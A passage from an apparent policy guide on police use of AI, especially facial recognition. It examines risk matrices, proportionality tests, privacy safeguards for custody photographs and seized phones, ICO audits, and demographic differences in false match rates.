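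Read strictly, the rule would exclude any tool that could contribute to a wrongful arrest. It would also exclude eyewitness identification, if police applied the rule to it. Only 5 of the 25 cells in the matrix count as low risk, and even an insignificant harm scores 4 if it is likely. Few useful tools could pass all 24 questions if teams scored them honestly, so teams have a strong incentive to understate the risks.

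### Problems with the arithmetic

The numbers from 1 to 5 rank harms but do not measure how much worse one harm is than another. Multiplying these numbers can therefore put risks in the wrong order.

A matrix that multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 5, can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose harm is measured in hours taken from a person's life. A moderate harm takes 10 hours, and a catastrophic one, such as a long prison sentence for somebody else's crime, takes 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If "possible" means a 20% chance, the moderate harm takes 2 hours on average. If "very unlikely" means a 1 in 1,000 chance, the catastrophic harm takes 100 hours on average. The catastrophic risk is 50 times worse, but it scores 5 (1 × 5) while the moderate risk scores 9 (3 × 3), so a police force that worked down the list would deal with the moderate risk first. The catastrophic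 risk also gets the same score as an insignificant harm that is very likely.

It is also unclear whether likelihood refers to a single use of the tool or to a longer period. If one search in 10,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, a team could fairly call that very unlikely. But at the Metropolitan Police's rate of about 31,000 searches a year, it would happen about three times a year, and a team thinking about the whole year would call it very likely. INTERPOL and UNICRI do tell teams to settle the timeframe before they start, and the risk owner needs to know which timeframe the team chose.

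The project team's interest in getting approval can also affect the scores. If a score of 4 is blocking approval, the team can reclassify a night in a cell as a moderate harm, which makes the risk acceptable without any change to the tool.

Averaging risk scores can hide a serious risk. INTERPOL and UNICRI sensibly do not combine the 24 scores, but a busy agency might average them for a summary. A system with one risk scored 20 and 23 risks scored 2 averages 2.75, which looks low. If the risk scored 20 falls mainly on one neighbourhood, the average also hides who would suffer. A single impact score has this problem to some extent, because it covers everybody the system might affect. The questionnaire partly makes up for this with separate questions about discrimination and vulnerable groups.

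The questionnaire is still worth completing. It makes a team think about problems it might otherwise miss, such as a defendant who never learns that the police used AI. Each score has a space beside it for a risk owner and comments, so a reviewer can challenge a particular number. The rule about low risks is too strict, but it usefully prevents a force from excusing a severe harm by promising that it will be rare, and makes the force think about what officers do with the output.

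A police force can avoid the worst problems by keeping likelihood and impact scores separate and dealing with severe harms first, whatever the product of the two scores. It could also ask someone outside the project to score the risks before seeing the team's scores. If their scores for a risk differ by more than a point, the outsider and the team probably have different events in mind.

The questionnaire does not score benefits, so better scores would still not show whether a use is justified. Software that searches for missing children could have the same risk scores as software that searches for people who drop litter.

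### The proportionality test

Under human rights law, courts weigh an intrusion against its purpose. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) explains the test that English courts use, from the 2013 Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. Once the intrusion has a legal basis, the court asks four questions, which a police force can also ask before it acts. The table applies them to the search for the shop robber.

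| Question | Applied to the robbery |
|---|---|
| Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? | Catching a robber probably is. Catching someone who dropped litter probably isn't. |
| Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective? | There is if the still shows enough of his face. A search with a hopelessly blurred image would intrude on people for nothing. |
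| Is a less intrusive measure available? | If the shop assistant knows the robber's name, officers should start there. |
| Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests? | The force weighs the intrusion on people in the database, and the risk to anyone it wrongly matches, against the value of catching him. |

The word "necessity" causes confusion here. Janjeva and colleagues found that some of the practitioners they interviewed used it to mean a pressing social need, which is part of the question about the objective, while others meant that no less intrusive measure was available. If a form has a single box marked "necessity", a police force can fill it in by showing that robbery is a serious problem, without considering less intrusive ways to address it.

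According to *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, which applies the test to the regulation of AI developers, a measure is necessary if no less restrictive means would be equally effective. Showing the still to local officers is less intrusive than searching millions of photographs, but if they would recognise far fewer people, that option does not make the search unnecessary. A force therefore needs to know how well both methods work, but it often has figures for neither.

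Some legal scholars would rely more on the search for less intrusive measures than on the final balance, because the search makes decision-makers look at real alternatives. They have a point, since the balance has no common unit and nobody can say how many solved robberies would justify a stranger's loss of privacy. Supporters of the test reply that people can weigh things reasonably without measuring them exactly. Even so, Lord Reed and Lord Sumption disagreed in *Bank Mellat* itself about both less intrusive measures and the fair balance. Janjeva and colleagues also cite a study in which legal experts' existing policy preferences appeared to affect whether they judged an action proportionate.

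How much the number of people affected should count is especially contentious. In the Bridges case, on live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that a negligible intrusion does not become more serious by "simple multiplication" across everyone who experiences it. Critics argue that scanning a whole crowd puts a population under surveillance, which is worse than the sum of many brief scans.

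The four questions therefore cannot stop people from reaching the answer they prefer, but they make it easier to find where two people disagree. If one officer thinks the shop assistant's evidence is good enough and another doesn't, they can talk to the shop assistant.

### Europol's seven steps

An assessment written before a project starts can simply confirm what its writers already believe. *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), published by Europol, the EU's police agency, offers a method that begins with people's objections and requires assessors to consider several options. Police representatives from seven countries developed the method, drawing on the work of hospital ethics committees. The method assumes that lawyers have already dealt with the legal questions.

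One of the group's examples concerns stolen power tools, which thieves often sell on sites such as eBay. A police agency wants software that would copy second-hand adverts in bulk, known as scraping, and compare them with a database of stolen tools. The seven steps go as follows:

1. State the moral problem. Scraping is much faster than searching by hand, but it often breaks the marketplaces' terms of service.
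2. List the relevant facts. Thefts are rising and the police solve few of them. Some victims have found their own tools online and put themselves in danger trying to get them back.
3. List the people affected and their views. Honest sellers, for instance, may accept that an officer will look up a particular advert but not that the police will process all of them.
4. Choose the values that matter most, usually three to five. The group picked public safety, privacy, fairness and transparency.
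5. Draw up options that respect those values. The agency could continue with occasional manual searches, put more officers on them, scrape when investigating particular thefts, or also use machine learning to flag suspicious accounts.
6. Test whether each option is right, then compare the consequences of those that pass.
7. Summarise the reasoning.

The test of rightness has four questions. Would the use always be appropriate in similar conditions? Do the police act in people's best interests, and not only as a means to other goals? Would the public accept the use if it became widely known? Does the agency have the skills and resources to take responsibility for it? If any answer is no, the agency should reject or modify the option. It then estimates the short-term and long-term effects of the remaining options on each party and chooses the one with the best overall outcome.

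The group decided that the agency should continue with occasional manual searches because scraping posed too great a risk to privacy and transparency. It recommended that the agency look into the legality and cost of scraping, as well as less intrusive technology, and said a later assessment might lead to a different decision.

One of Europol's own examples encouragingly ends in refusal, but its reasoning does not follow the method very well. The group had settled on manual searches before it reached the test of rightness, which then produced no clear "no". The group found public acceptance hard to assess, and the method has no rule for that. The comparison of consequences has columns only for the police and the public, with none for the honest sellers from the third step. Finally, the summary calls scraping unlawful, although the full analysis requires the agency to find out whether it is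 lawful.

Another example, software that searches CCTV footage for objects or for people who fit a description, shows how much the method leaves to judgment. Public acceptance was again hard to assess, and the supplier had refused to give any information about the tool's accuracy. This time the group approved the tool, on condition that the police consult the public first, use it only for defined purposes, get a senior officer's approval and be confident in its accuracy before deploying it. Both decisions are defensible, since the police already hold the CCTV footage, but they differ because of the group's judgment about privacy, not because of the seven steps.

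Europol acknowledges that the method "does not produce definitive answers". It is meant to show whether people disagree about the facts, the parties, the values or the options. The power tools example succeeds by that measure, because a reader can see exactly where its argument goes wrong.

### Questions without a verdict

Janjeva and colleagues developed a more technical set of questions for British police and intelligence agencies, after interviews and focus groups with 14 officials, officers and lawyers. The questions help a decision-maker apply the legal test to software that analyses data the agency has already collected. They fall into six groups: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources.

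For example, a police force might want to use software that ranks the conversations on a seized phone. It would check whether the phone contains messages to a lawyer and whether officers could search fewer messages (datasets), and whether the ranking feeds automatically into another system (results). It would ask how many conversations officers can realistically read (human inspection) and whether they can change the threshold (tool design). It would also have to say how long it will keep the data and how urgently it needs an answer.

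Janjeva and colleagues suggest graphing how some of these factors affect one another. For example, when the software is less certain about which conversations matter, officers usually have to read more of them, including more that are unrelated to the crime. The force could plot uncertainty against the number of conversations read and look for the point where the curve suddenly steepens. This method uses measurements where they exist, without converting them into an intrusion score.

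The framework also covers two problems that are easy to miss when assessing a single project. The first is the combined intrusion of several systems that feed into each other. The second is a tool that needs a lot of personal data for training now but should reduce intrusion later, for example by helping an agency collect less. Janjeva and colleagues recommend checking afterwards whether intrusion actually falls, because otherwise agencies could justify almost any collection today by promising more privacy later.

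The framework calls for more internal scrutiny of riskier proposals and, by design, gives no verdict of "proportionate" or "not proportionate". Leaving out a verdict avoids false precision, but it also means that a force can answer every question badly and still go ahead. The framework covers only privacy, so a force would have to assess discrimination or the right to a fair trial separately.

The framework has already influenced official guidance. The *AI Assessment Framework* builds on it and arranges the questions by life-cycle stage. This guidance comes from the Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of covert powers in the UK. The final stage covers who can see the results, whether they have the right training, and how staff report harm. The panel states that its questions have no correct or incorrect answers, and IPCO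 says on its *Technology Advisory Panel* page that the panel's advice is not IPCO's regulatory position. Calder chairs the panel, so its adoption of the framework is not an independent endorsement.

An earlier checklist from the panel, the *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022), puts a star beside the factors that usually carry more weight, such as the urgency of the need and the gravity of the crime. This seems a good compromise, because a busy officer can see which factors to consider first without having to give each one an exact numerical weight.

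### Grading AI output like intelligence

Oswald, Chambers and Paul (2023) argue that police should treat a model's output as intelligence, because both are uncertain and police already grade intelligence by its source and reliability. Their scoring matrix awards between 10 and 60 points for good or bad features of a tool, including bias testing, how well the developers cleaned the data, whether they designed the tool for the task, and whether officers have had training. An officer adds up the points and compares the total with a set of ranges to see how far to trust the output.

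The matrix is simple enough for a non-specialist officer to use, and can help a force discard a poor tool early. It may also encourage suppliers to publish their test results, since publication earns points. But adding points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A tool with no bias testing might recover the lost points through training and a published report, neither of which makes it less biased. A minimum score for each essential feature would prevent this.

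The matrix is also narrower than the proportionality test. It helps show whether a tool is reliable enough for its purpose, but even a perfectly reliable tool can be far too intrusive for a minor offence.

Nobody has yet shown that either model improves decisions. For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues asked people connected with West Midlands Police's data ethics committee about structured frameworks in general. A community representative strongly favoured them because they would make the police record their reasons. One committee member feared that a framework could become "tick boxy" and draw attention away from what the police would do with a tool. Another complained that talk of necessity and proportionality was already a "ritual incantation". Oswald and colleagues concluded that both models might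 help but need further testing. Oswald co-wrote both models and chairs the committee, so someone else should run the tests.

The study did find a small example of graded output in use. A West Midlands tool that forecasts monthly crime levels shows its error rate on screen, beside a scale that expresses the uncertainty in terms officers can understand. This is easier for a monthly forecast than for a face match, because the police can check the forecast against the recorded crimes at the end of the month.

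### What a score can settle

A police force can measure how many false leads a face search produces at each threshold, how many people's records it searches, and how long an investigator waits for a result. The force can use these measurements to determine whether a new version is worse than the old one or a supplier has met the accuracy target. Rough scores can help it decide which risks to examine first.

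Risk scores cannot settle whether a use is legal. INTERPOL and UNICRI ask teams to multiply the likelihood of breaking the law by the impact, but also note that agencies should not break the law in any case. A 2023 ruling reported by Janjeva and colleagues shows why that note is necessary. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, criticised the use of the label "high legal risk" for failures that were actually unlawful.

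Scoring also cannot determine how much privacy people should give up to catch a robber, or whose privacy it should be. Some of the practitioners Janjeva and colleagues interviewed worried that a mathematical approach would give "false confidence", especially in cases that are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly wrong. One lawyer thought percentages could help explain a case to the judges who review surveillance warrants, but doubted that they could reflect all the circumstances. Using percentages this way seems reasonable, as long as the judge can see the reasons behind the number and reject it.

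CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a civil-society paper, argues that a closed questionnaire is not enough for the rights assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. It says that people inside and outside the agency should discuss the particular use and hear the reasons for the decision, and that refusing the use should always be an option.

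## Privacy: limiting whose data is used and for what

The search for the shop robber uses data about millions of people who had nothing to do with the robbery. The developer trained the software on photographs of strangers, the police database includes people officers arrested and then released, and the still may show other customers. Even if a force has good reasons to run the search, it has to limit what data it uses about all these people.

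In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 requires police to collect personal data for a specific purpose, use no more than that purpose needs (data minimisation), and keep it no longer than necessary. The police force normally decides why and how the data is used, which makes it the controller, so it remains responsible when a supplier runs the software. The rules are stricter for facial recognition. In August 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said that police use must be strictly necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office released statement on application of data protection law*.

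### Safeguards from training to deletion

The table shows one sensible way for a force to divide the work for face searches.

| Point in the system | Whose data | Main safeguard | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | People whose pictures taught the model | Check that the developer obtained them lawfully | Developer, with the buyer's project team asking for proof |
| Reference database | People photographed in custody | Delete pictures the police have no lawful reason to keep | The force that took the picture |
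| Watchlist | People the police want to find | Set written criteria for inclusion and delete the list after use | The officer who authorises the deployment |
| Search | The unknown person and anyone else in the picture | Require a policing purpose and crop out bystanders | Investigator and search operator |
| Results | People on the candidate list | Set a deletion date that allows for disclosure and appeals | Records manager |
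| Sharing and supplier access | All of the above | Use approved systems and limit what the supplier can see | Data protection and security staff |

Some tools explain a classification by showing a similar example from their training data. If the developer trained the tool on old police cases, an examiner could see a stranger's private file. Sanna and colleagues therefore want developers to anonymise case data and design explanations that do not reveal it. They also recommend running some forensic models locally, which avoids sending evidence to an outside server.

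A watchlist needs limits on both who can be included and which pictures can be used, because a force may have a good reason to look for someone but hold only a picture that it should have deleted. Essex Police fill their watchlists from crime data and intelligence, and do not routinely record the lists' demographic make-up, according to their *LFR understanding the results* (2026). The force's reason is that personal characteristics play no part in selection. However, the ICO wants every force to test for discrimination arising from watchlist composition, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A force could do this and still follow data minimisation by counting the people in each group, keeping the totals and discarding the individual entries.

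### A custody photograph after release

Suppose police arrest a woman for shoplifting, photograph her and release her without charge. The force uploads her picture to the Police National Database. Operators anywhere in the country may then compare her face with those of unknown women they are trying to identify. She has no conviction and probably doesn't know about these searches.

According to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*, the High Court ruled in 2012 that keeping such pictures was unlawful because the police treated people without convictions the same as people with them. The government's main response, in 2017, was to let people ask for deletion. If the woman applies, her force should normally delete the picture unless it has an exceptional reason to keep it. People with convictions have a weaker claim and generally have to wait years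 before they can ask.

People who are arrested but not convicted have to ask the police to delete their custody photographs, though they are unlikely to know this. They have to find out that the photograph exists, learn that they can object to the police keeping it, and write to the force that arrested them. Since the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, the police have had to destroy most DNA samples and fingerprints from unconvicted people without waiting for a request, but Parliament did not extend that rule to custody photographs.

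Forces are also supposed to review the pictures they hold, but they have done this badly. Computer Weekly reports that Tony Eastaugh, then the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales, warned that police still held millions of custody images unlawfully and could use them for facial recognition. In November 2026, 14 years after the judgment, the police inspectorate for England and Wales again found pictures that forces should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

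It would be better for the force's records system to delete the photograph automatically when a case ends without a conviction, unless a named officer enters a reason to keep it. This requires a reliable link between the photograph and the case outcome, which may be stored in different systems. While forces build that link, they could at least block searches of photographs whose status they have not checked, because a wrongly kept photograph does much less harm if nobody can search it.

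Deletion can also make searches more accurate. If each stranger's photograph had a 1 in 10 million chance of scoring above the match threshold, a search of 16.5 million photographs would return 1.65 wrong faces on average. If the police deleted 3 million of them, the average would fall to 1.35.

### A seized phone

Officers arrest a suspect in a robbery and seize his phone. It contains 40,000 messages, of which 200 concern the robbery. Most of the rest involve people who are not suspects, including his sister, who has written to him about her health, and a friend who owes him money. None of these people agreed to let police search their messages, and most will never learn that it happened.

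Without AI, an examiner might search for the shop's name and read the messages from that week. This is fairly private but could easily miss a plan made a month earlier in slang. Triage software can rank all 40,000 messages by their likely relevance to the robbery. Sanna and colleagues favour this kind of filtering on privacy grounds.

How much the examiner sees depends on the search settings. Suppose 200 messages are relevant. A strict setting returns 500 messages, including 150 of the relevant ones, while a looser setting returns 3,000, including 190. The looser search finds 40 more relevant messages but exposes 2,460 more irrelevant ones. For a robbery, the force might start with the strict setting and loosen it only if the first results justify doing so. For a kidnapping, where missing one message could lead to a death, it would be reasonable to start with the looser setting.

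Software can also widen a search because it checks files so quickly. An examiner with two days would never have opened all 12,000 pictures on the phone. A classifier can check every one for drugs, weapons or cash, and flag a photograph of the suspect's cousin holding what looks like cannabis. Face-matching software could group the pictures by person and show who spends time with whom. If the force kept those results and compared them with other seized phones, it would have a map of friendships among people it never suspected of anything. The software has processed everybody's private messages, even though the examiner may have read fewer of them than before.

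The force therefore needs to limit what the software analyses as well as what it displays. Before the search, the investigator should write down the question, the dates and the types of file that could answer it. The examiner then turns off unrelated classifiers and logs each change to the settings. An examiner who finds something unexpected, such as evidence of child abuse, should stop and ask a supervisor to authorise a wider search. The force should delete the software's index of the phone once the index is no longer needed, because deleting only the exported messages would leave the sister's messages searchable.

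Deleting the full copy of the suspect's messages early would protect his sister's privacy but could destroy evidence for his alibi, because the defence may need a message that the software ranked low. The force can keep the original copy locked for the court process and restrict who may search it and for what purpose.

Victims' phones require particular care. When a victim or witness hands over a phone voluntarily, the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 allows officers to extract information only for a reasonable line of enquiry, and only if extraction is necessary and proportionate. A victim who expects the police to read ten years of messages may decide not to report the crime. Good triage software could make this less likely if officers can tell her truthfully what it will and won't examine.

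### What a data protection impact assessment must contain

A force has to settle most of these questions before it switches the software on. Under the Data Protection Act, it must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment must contain at least four things:

- A general description of the processing. For phone triage, this means whose phones the force will search, which kinds of data it will analyse and who will see the results.
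- An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, including those of the suspect's contacts.
- The measures planned to deal with those risks, such as date limits or checks on a sample of low-ranked messages.
- The safeguards and security that will protect the data and let the force demonstrate that it has complied with the law.

The force's data protection officer advises on the assessment, but the force is responsible for it. If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, the force must consult the ICO before starting.

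An assessment can cover all four headings and still be inadequate if its entries are vague. A reviewer learns almost nothing from "The supplier stores data securely." A useful entry would state where the supplier stores the data, which of its staff can open the files, and when it deletes its copies. An assessment can also fail because it starts from a false assumption. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's DPIA deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that its live facial recognition did not infringe the right to privacy.

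The Metropolitan Police had no data protection impact assessment when its staff began using Auror, a platform through which shops and police share information about retail crime. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that staff used the platform without formal approval between March 2023 and September 2024, through about 500 accounts. From January 2024 they uploaded the names, dates of birth, home addresses or other details of 179 people, three of them under 18. One officer had recognised suspects in a shop's CCTV pictures and added their full names.

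In October 2026 the ICO issued the Met with a reprimand and an enforcement notice. It found that the force had unlawfully shared data when law enforcement did not require it, had failed to assess the risks first, and still lacked adequate measures to stop staff from using unapproved technology. An assessor would probably have asked why a shop needed a suspect's home address, which is hard to justify. But a DPIA only helps if somebody knows that the project exists, so the Met also needed technical controls on which websites staff could upload data to, and managers who noticed when hundreds of accounts appeared.

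The Met wrote a DPIA for its pilot of Foundry, a data platform made by the American company Palantir. Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, finds gaps in how the assessment deals with surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. This is a journalist's analysis, and the ICO has not made such a finding. Outsiders could criticise the pilot in this detail only because they could read the assessment, which is a good reason to publish DPIAs, with redactions where disclosure would endanger an investigation.

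### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO has also audited five forces in England and Wales that use facial recognition, beginning with South Wales and Gwent, to check whether their practice matches their documents. The *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) covers live use by South Wales Police and retrospective use by both forces. Auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. They assessed whether each use was necessary and proportionate, whether its design was fair and accurate, and whether the forces could show that they complied with the law from start to finish.

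Both kinds of use received the top rating, "high" assurance. South Wales Police could show that it had lawfully obtained the pictures on its watchlists, and it consulted the appropriate people inside and outside the force when writing DPIAs. Staff assessed every retrospective search afterwards. The ICO still made 17 recommendations, 11 of them about retrospective searches. Its main concerns were out-of-date documents and poor records of how long the forces keep data. If one document gives a limit of 30 days and another gives 90, staff cannot know when to delete a picture.

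The high rating deserves some caution. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* notes that the ICO agreed the scope of the audit with the two forces. The ICO warns that its ratings are not necessarily a comprehensive assessment of compliance, and its summary does not explain how the forces keep unlawfully held custody pictures out of watchlists. Even if a picture came from a lawful arrest, the force may no longer be allowed to use it.

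The next audits covered Essex and Leicestershire. The ICO reports that Essex had paused its live deployments before the audit after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. Leicestershire used only retrospective searches, which it had first tried in 2015. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the ICO told Leicestershire to give its data protection staff suitable technical training and to cover searches of the Police National Database in its facial recognition policy. The policy had apparently omitted these searches, although the database was the force's largest source of faces.

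The ICO published its overall findings on 18 August 2026. It had made 107 recommendations to the five forces, which accepted all of them fully or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. If that total includes the 17 for South Wales and Gwent, the other three forces received 90 between them, so the favourable first audit was a poor guide to the rest. The forces agreed to work on the following:

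- senior oversight, training and clear responsibilities for staff
- records of what data they use, where it comes from and who receives it
- the sources of pictures for retrospective searches, and how long they keep them
- checks on accuracy and bias

Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that compliance was better for live than for retrospective facial recognition. Live use happens in public, with vans and signs, and has attracted most of the protests and court cases, while retrospective searches happen at a desk. This probably explains much of the difference.

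The ICO's totals combine full and partial acceptance of its recommendations. A force that agreed to write a retention policy but not to delete old photographs might count as having partially accepted a recommendation. The better test will be a follow-up audit that samples photographs and checks whether the force still has a lawful reason to hold each one.

### Faces scraped from the internet

All of these safeguards depend on the police controlling the database. Clearview AI, an American company, built its own by copying billions of pictures from the internet without asking the people in them. An officer who uploads a photograph to Clearview can search pictures of people who have never had any contact with the police, and may give the company a picture of a suspect or victim. The ICO issued an enforcement notice against Clearview in 2022 (ICO, 2026), and Clearview challenged it in the tribunals.

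In June 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had broken the country's Privacy Act by using Clearview, because a public body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP had first told the commissioner it did not use the software. It later said it had used Clearview mainly to find child victims of online sexual abuse, but it could not satisfactorily account for most of its hundreds of searches.

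The RCMP disputed the legal finding but agreed to follow the recommendations, which included assessing outside companies' data practices and training its staff. It set up a national programme to review new technology before officers use it in investigations. By then it had lost access to Clearview's software, since the company left the Canadian market in 2020. The programme was still worthwhile, because individual officers had been able to start using the software before anyone with the right expertise had reviewed it.

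### What narrow limits cost

Finding abused children is the most persuasive reason to search widely. A child in an abuse video is unlikely to appear in a custody database but may well appear in a relative's holiday pictures online. Similarly, when police seize a phone in a robbery case, a search confined to the robbery might miss evidence of a second victim. Old custody photographs can also help, because some people the police release without charge later commit crimes.

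Police leaders and ministers argue strongly for police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, the National Police Chiefs' Council encourages officers to use "every tool at their disposal", including retrospective searches, when they have a reasonable line of inquiry and a clear policing purpose. Supporters of Auror also say that it quadrupled the number of London shoplifters brought to justice.

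These figures measure the results of whole systems, and few critics deny that face searches solve crimes. To show what it would lose under a particular limit, a force would need to know how many of those criminals it identified only from pictures it should have deleted. It could find out by recording the legal status of the matching photograph each time a search leads to a conviction. Likewise, Auror may have helped to catch shoplifters because shops sent the police better evidence, which they could have done without officers sending them home addresses in return.

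Digital rights groups went further in a joint letter to the Home Office in June 2026, which set out what they consider the minimum human rights protections for police facial recognition (Computer Weekly, *Civil society*, 2026). For *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI*, Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson (2023) interviewed 111 people in eight countries about police use of AI against terrorism and cybercrime. Few wanted the police to stop using AI, and they suggested training and legal rules more often than limits on data. Those who wanted limits asked the police to collect only what they need, blur the faces of people who are not suspects, and quickly discard irrelevant information. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and people may accept more intrusion to prevent terrorism than to investigate minor crimes such as shoplifting.

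A workable compromise is to start with a narrow search and allow a wider one for serious crimes, with a recorded reason and approval from someone outside the investigation. In an emergency, approval could take minutes. The compromise would preserve most of the benefit in the cases police cite most often, without making every unconvicted person permanently searchable for minor thefts. It would not justify using Clearview, because an officer's good reason for a search does not make the company's collection of photos lawful.

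The British government now plans to put some of these limits into a new law. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for users of facial recognition, and an independent body that can enforce standards. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality and whether the new body will have enough resources. Parliament could settle much of this for custody photographs by requiring automatic deletion, as it did for DNA and fingerprints in 2012.

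## Fairness: measuring unequal errors and setting thresholds

Face-search software can mistake anyone in the police database for somebody else, but it does so more often with some groups. To treat people fairly, a police force has to know how large the difference is and which groups it harms. It also has to choose a match threshold, which determines how many mistakes the software makes and of which kind.

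### Two error rates

For people who are in the database, the true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person. If police search for 1,000 people whose photographs they hold and the software finds 990 of them, the rate is 99%. For people who are not in the database, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return any candidate, since every candidate is then the wrong person. If 27 of 1,000 such searches return candidates, the rate is 2.7%.

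Raising the match threshold lowers both rates, because it removes strangers from the candidate lists but also some correct matches from poor photographs.

False positives also rise with the size of the database, so deleting old custody photographs can make searches more accurate. If each stranger's photograph has a chance p of scoring above the threshold and the database holds N photographs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1 in 10 million, a search of 180,000 photographs has a 1.8% chance of returning a stranger. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national database's software gives the number of custody images as 19 million, and a search of that many has an 85% chance. The real increase is probably less steep, because the formula treats photographs as independent, while the police hold several pictures of some people and some faces resemble many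 others. Even so, a buyer can't make much use of a false positive rate without knowing how many photographs the testers used.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database's software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, on pictures of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers posed for custody-style photographs and for less formal ones taken with a smartphone and an ordinary camera, and took selfies. The laboratory added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, which were split evenly between Asian, Black and White women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's picture in this set and 3,914 with it removed.

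With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but these were only searches for people who were in the database. The next table shows the laboratory's overall rates as counts.

| Match threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Only wrong people returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |
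| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |

Overall, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes nearly all the false positives, while the software misses only 16 more people in every 1,000. But these figures differ greatly between groups.

| Group | False positives per 1,000 at 0.80 | Missed per 1,000 at 0.80 | False positives per 1,000 at 0.90 | Missed per 1,000 at 0.90 |
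|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 | 13 | 0 | 87 |
| Asian | 40 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Black | 55 | 8 | 0 | 131 |
| Black women | 99 | 6 | 0 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 11 | 0 | 170 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the groups barely differ in how often the software misses someone, but they differ widely in false positives. Black women account for almost all of the false positives among Black people. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the software misses Black men about eight times as often as Asian people. A force cannot remove both gaps by changing the threshold, at least with this software.

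The false positive rate also varied by age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people aged 42 and over. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* lists older people among those with higher error rates, but the laboratory found that their false positive rate was lower.

Some of these rates rest on very few errors. White volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches for absent people, so a rate of 0.04% corresponds to about one false positive, and a second would have doubled it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at certain settings. Another error or two among the white women would have made that multiple much smaller. The gap itself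 is not in doubt, because the standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, which puts the plausible range at about 5% to 15%, far above the rate for any white group.

### Who bears the errors

A false positive affects a woman in the database who looks like the woman in the probe image and who may become a suspect in a crime she knows nothing about. It does not directly affect the woman in the probe image, since the police still don't know who she is. The National Physical Laboratory notes that most candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so searching for unknown Black women puts other Black women at risk.

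Missed matches hurt different people than false matches do. If the software fails to find a robber, he benefits at the expense of anyone he robs next. Police also use face searches to identify missing people and the dead, so a setting that misses more Black men may leave more of their families not knowing what happened to them.

A ratio between two groups can mislead when reported without the underlying rates. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly ranked first if police ran equal numbers of searches for each group. With no threshold, 20% of these wrong candidates were Black women and 13% were White men. At a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 37% and 4%, a wider relative gap that looks much less fair. But the threshold left both groups better off, because only 34% of searches returned anyone. Per 1,000 searches, the number of Black women wrongly ranked first fell from 200 to about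 126, and the number of White men fell from 130 to about 14.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the best-performing system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio is hard to interpret without the men's rate. The problem could be serious if that rate is one in a thousand, or negligible if it is one in a hundred million.

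Who the police search for also affects which groups appear among the wrong candidates. The laboratory recalculated its results at 0.70 as if probe images had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. Black women then made up 9% of the wrong top candidates, down from 37%, and White men 29%, up from 4%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can have a larger effect on fairness than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but the bias remains. Black women are about 1% of people arrested in the laboratory's figures, so their share of the wrong candidates would still be about nine times their share of arrests. White men are 69% of people arrested, and their share of the wrong candidates would be less than half their share of arrests.

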